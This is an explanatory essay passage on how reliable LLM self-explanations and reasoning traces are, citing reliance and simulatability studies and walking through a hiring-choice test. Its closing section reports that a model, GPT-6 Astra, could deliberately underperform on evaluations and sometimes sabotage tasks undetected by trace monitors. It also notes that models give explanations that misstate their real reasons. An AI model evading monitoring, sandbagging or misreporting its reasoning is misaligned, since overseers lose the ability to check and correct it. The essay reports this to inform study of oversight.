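Hesitation is also a weaker sign of failure from a model than from a person. In Li and colleagues' comparison, people spent a larger share of their remarks on their own limits when they failed, but models did not. Wording can also vary independently of the reasoning. For a user study, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) edited particular expressions in reasoning chains to change how confident they sounded, and separately changed whether the reasoning was correct.

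A model's stated confidence may carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a model's explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour when its stated confidence was higher. But the paper describes the evidence on whether models can judge their own correctness as inconsistent. A user has reason to check an answer that comes with "I'm not sure", but a confident tone doesn't make checking unnecessary.

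Fluency is better evidence of knowledge in people than in models, because trying to explain something tends to show people what they don't know, as Rozenblit and Keil found. A model's reasoning trace can be coherent throughout and still end in a wrong answer. That coherence can mislead other models too. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of the answers in one dataset without seeing the reasoning, though only 23.2% were correct, and accepted more when it could read the reasoning.

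### How explanations change what readers believe

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations affect people. Each of 308 participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Fewer than half of an earlier group had answered each question correctly. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on four. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources, so each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers.

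The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The high agreement with wrong answers partly reflects the choice of questions, since the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. The changes between rows are more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong, while links made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. If we average the two columns, participants answered 44.5% of questions correctly with the bare answer, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with links.

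Explanations also made participants more confident and less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without links, a follow-up question might have exposed the error. Without an explanation, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one, but with an explanation only 27.6% did.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Contradictions seem to help people notice errors, but most participants still accepted the answer. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions may also have affected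 the result.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Asking the chatbot to explain further may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again using follow-up requests such as "Explain step by step". Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Many had been right the first time and had no reason to change, but the study provides little evidence that a longer explanation will reveal a mistake.

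Neither study included a group that read the same explanations under a person's name. Readers might have trusted a human author just as much, so the results show that explanations persuade readers, but not that a model persuades them more easily than a person would.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* shows that an explanation can please readers even when the model that wrote it didn't know the reason for what it was explaining. A model explained why a system had recommended particular films. In one version, it was told the actual connection between the film and something the user had watched. In another, it made up the user's tastes, having received only the film's title, a note that the user knew little about recommender systems, and an instruction to make the system more transparent.

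In the study, 216 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 on six measures, including transparency and their own satisfaction. Each person saw eight explanations from one of five versions. The version with the made-up tastes had the highest average rating, 3.63, and the one with the real connection had the lowest, 3.12. The version with the real connection was also the shortest, at about 28 words. Longer explanations received higher ratings, as did those that were harder to read.

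The raters were judging recommendations made for somebody else, so they couldn't easily tell that the tastes were invented. A user reading about their own tastes might notice, but they couldn't check a claim about how the system works from their own experience. The raters were most impressed by explanations written without any information about how the system works.

### Predicting the answer to a changed question

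Ratings of an explanation don't show whether the reasons it gives are the ones that affected the answer. A better test is whether the explanation helps a reader predict how the model would answer a slightly different question, a property called counterfactual simulatability. If a model's explanation for a probable diagnosis of heart disease is the patient's age, a reader should expect a different answer, or at least a less certain one, for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

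Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most came from widely used datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details. Five models, some of them also among the 18, acted as readers. They saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculated

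gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if readers predict correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.3. A perfect explanation would score 1, and one that made predictions worse would score below 0.

Every model's explanations helped readers predict its behaviour on average, with gains between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about a model's behaviour. Models sometimes gave different answers to the same question at random, but this could account for only a minority of the remaining error. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 35.6%, while a reader who always knew its most likely answer would have achieved 77.8%.

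The explanations could also mislead. In roughly 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five readers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have been the complete reason, although it sounded like one, because following it means continuing straight in both cases.

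The pattern was less worrying on the income questions, where explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the explanations misled mostly because the models described their use of relevant facts poorly, not because they concealed prejudice. That may be true of these questions, but the dilemma shows that it isn't always true.

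Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the gains were almost as large. The gains therefore don't by themselves show that models were reporting their own reasons. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. The difference was smaller in other families, but the model's own explanations gave the larger gain in all of them.

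So most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible justification of the answer, which any capable model could write. The small extra benefit may reflect something like self-knowledge, and it also appeared in the Gemma family, which had no reasoning traces to draw on. But a reader who relies on sensible justifications will do worst when a model's behaviour departs from them, which is when an accurate explanation would be most useful.

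### Which kinds of explanation help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small models answered both questions in each pair, and GPT-5-mini tried to predict each model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to the other. The table gives the range across the three models.

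| Explanation that GPT-5-mini received | Rise in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts of the passage, reworded fluently by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

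The researchers found the influential sentences and words by changing parts of the passage and seeing how the output changed. This evidence was much less useful when reworded into smoother prose than when presented in the plain template with the full sentence. The reworded version may have lost information because it had to be a single concise sentence, but its readability clearly didn't make up for that.

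Reasoning traces have an advantage partly because they help the reader understand the task. One question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the trace, the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That information helps a reader understand both the passage and the model. Hong and Roth found that a trace from one model also helped predict the other models' answers. Llama's traces raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the others.

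The readers in both of these comparisons were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), also by Hong and Roth, included human participants and found that explanations improved their predictions too. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the question. People also became more confident when they saw explanations, and in this case the improvement in their predictions gave them some reason to be.

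### Testing a model's reasons

Users can test a model's explanation without special tools. Suppose an employer gives a chatbot two job applications, and it chooses Alice over Ben, citing her experience managing a team and her ability to speak Spanish. If these are the real reasons, swapping the order of the applications shouldn't change the choice, and removing either qualification from Alice's application should make the chatbot less likely to choose her.

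The employer asks each version of the question 20 times, because a single answer may be due to chance. She starts a new conversation each time, since a model that can see its earlier choice tends to repeat it. She also always words the request the same way, because asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out. The results below are invented.

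| Version | Times the chatbot chose Alice |
|---|---|
| Original, with Alice first | 18 of 20 |
| Ben first | 17 of 20 |
| Alice no longer speaks Spanish | 16 of 20 |
| Alice has not managed a team | 9 of 20 |
| Alice has neither advantage | 8 of 20 |

Swapping the order made almost no difference, so the chatbot wasn't just choosing whoever came first. If Alice's total had fallen to 3, her position would have mattered far more than either stated reason, as position did with the stockings.

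Removing the management experience cut Alice's total in half, which supports the explanation. Removing the Spanish only lowered it from 18 to 16, which could easily be chance. In the last two rows, where Alice has no management experience, she did about equally well with or without Spanish. This suggests that Spanish wouldn't have counted even if the management experience hadn't already been enough. Spanish may still be a good reason to hire her, but it doesn't seem to have been an important reason for the chatbot's choice.

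With neither advantage, Alice and Ben were chosen almost equally often. If the chatbot had still chosen Alice 17 times, something it hadn't mentioned would have been enough to produce that result, such as her name, her school or the length of her application. Because length could matter, the employer should replace each deleted item with something neutral of similar length. If she is worried about a factor the explanation leaves out, such as age or sex, she has to test it by changing that detail directly.

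These tests show what affects the chatbot's choice between these two applications, though the results might differ for another pair. They don't show that the chatbot knew why it chose Alice. The explanation was only half right, but it was useful because it gave the employer two specific claims to test.

### Four purposes

How much an explanation's shortcomings matter depends on what the reader wants it for. Kunz and Kuhlmann discuss four purposes: learning, trust, troubleshooting and safety.

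A model's humanlike habits of explanation help most when the reader wants to learn. A student who asks why batteries fail in winter benefits from a simplified account and a good example, even if neither helped produce the model's answer. The account needs to be true, however, and a student is badly placed to judge that. Kunz and Kuhlmann think researchers looking for new ideas are at less risk because they can judge a proposed theory themselves. They also suggest that a model that sometimes explains false claims may be more likely to make new connections, but they offer no evidence for this.

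Human-like explanations probably also increase trust, because users expect them. But Kunz and Kuhlmann define trust as confidence, justified or not, that the model works correctly. The participants who agreed with Theta's wrong answers trusted it in this sense. A developer who wants users' trust to be justified would do better to provide sources and point out contradictions than to make explanations more natural.

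The same habits can waste developers' time when they troubleshoot a model. If a model divides 12 by 4 and explains the result with a pizza, developers have no reason to look for the source of its arithmetic in training text about pizza. Selective explanations can also leave out the cause of a fault. Still, Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that patterns across many explanations can help. If a model keeps justifying wrong answers with the same false rule, developers can look for that rule in the training data and correct it. They would then have to check that the answers improve, since the rule may have affected only the explanations.

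Kunz and Kuhlmann use "safety" to mean that a person can oversee a model and take responsibility for how it is used. A competent overseer can compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge. For example, if a model's explanation is that a car has a flat battery because its headlights are dim, a mechanic can object that the headlights are working perfectly. Selective explanations make this comparison quicker, but they are dangerous if the overseer treats them as a complete list of what influenced the answer. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer can also mislead someone who is inattentive or new to the subject.

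### Why laboratories need readable traces

AI laboratories use reasoning traces for safety by having people or other models read them for signs that a model is planning to cheat on a test or exceed its instructions. This works only if the model does the relevant reasoning in its trace and writes it in ordinary human language. Models learn to write this way from human text, but later training or a new design could weaken the habit or move more of the reasoning out of the trace. A 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

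Monitoring a model's reasoning trace became less reliable with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over what appears in its trace than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and reports that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the company's chief scientist nevertheless said he was "deeply worried" by the trend.

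Astra also uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about its effect on Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would take the technique further and eventually build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.
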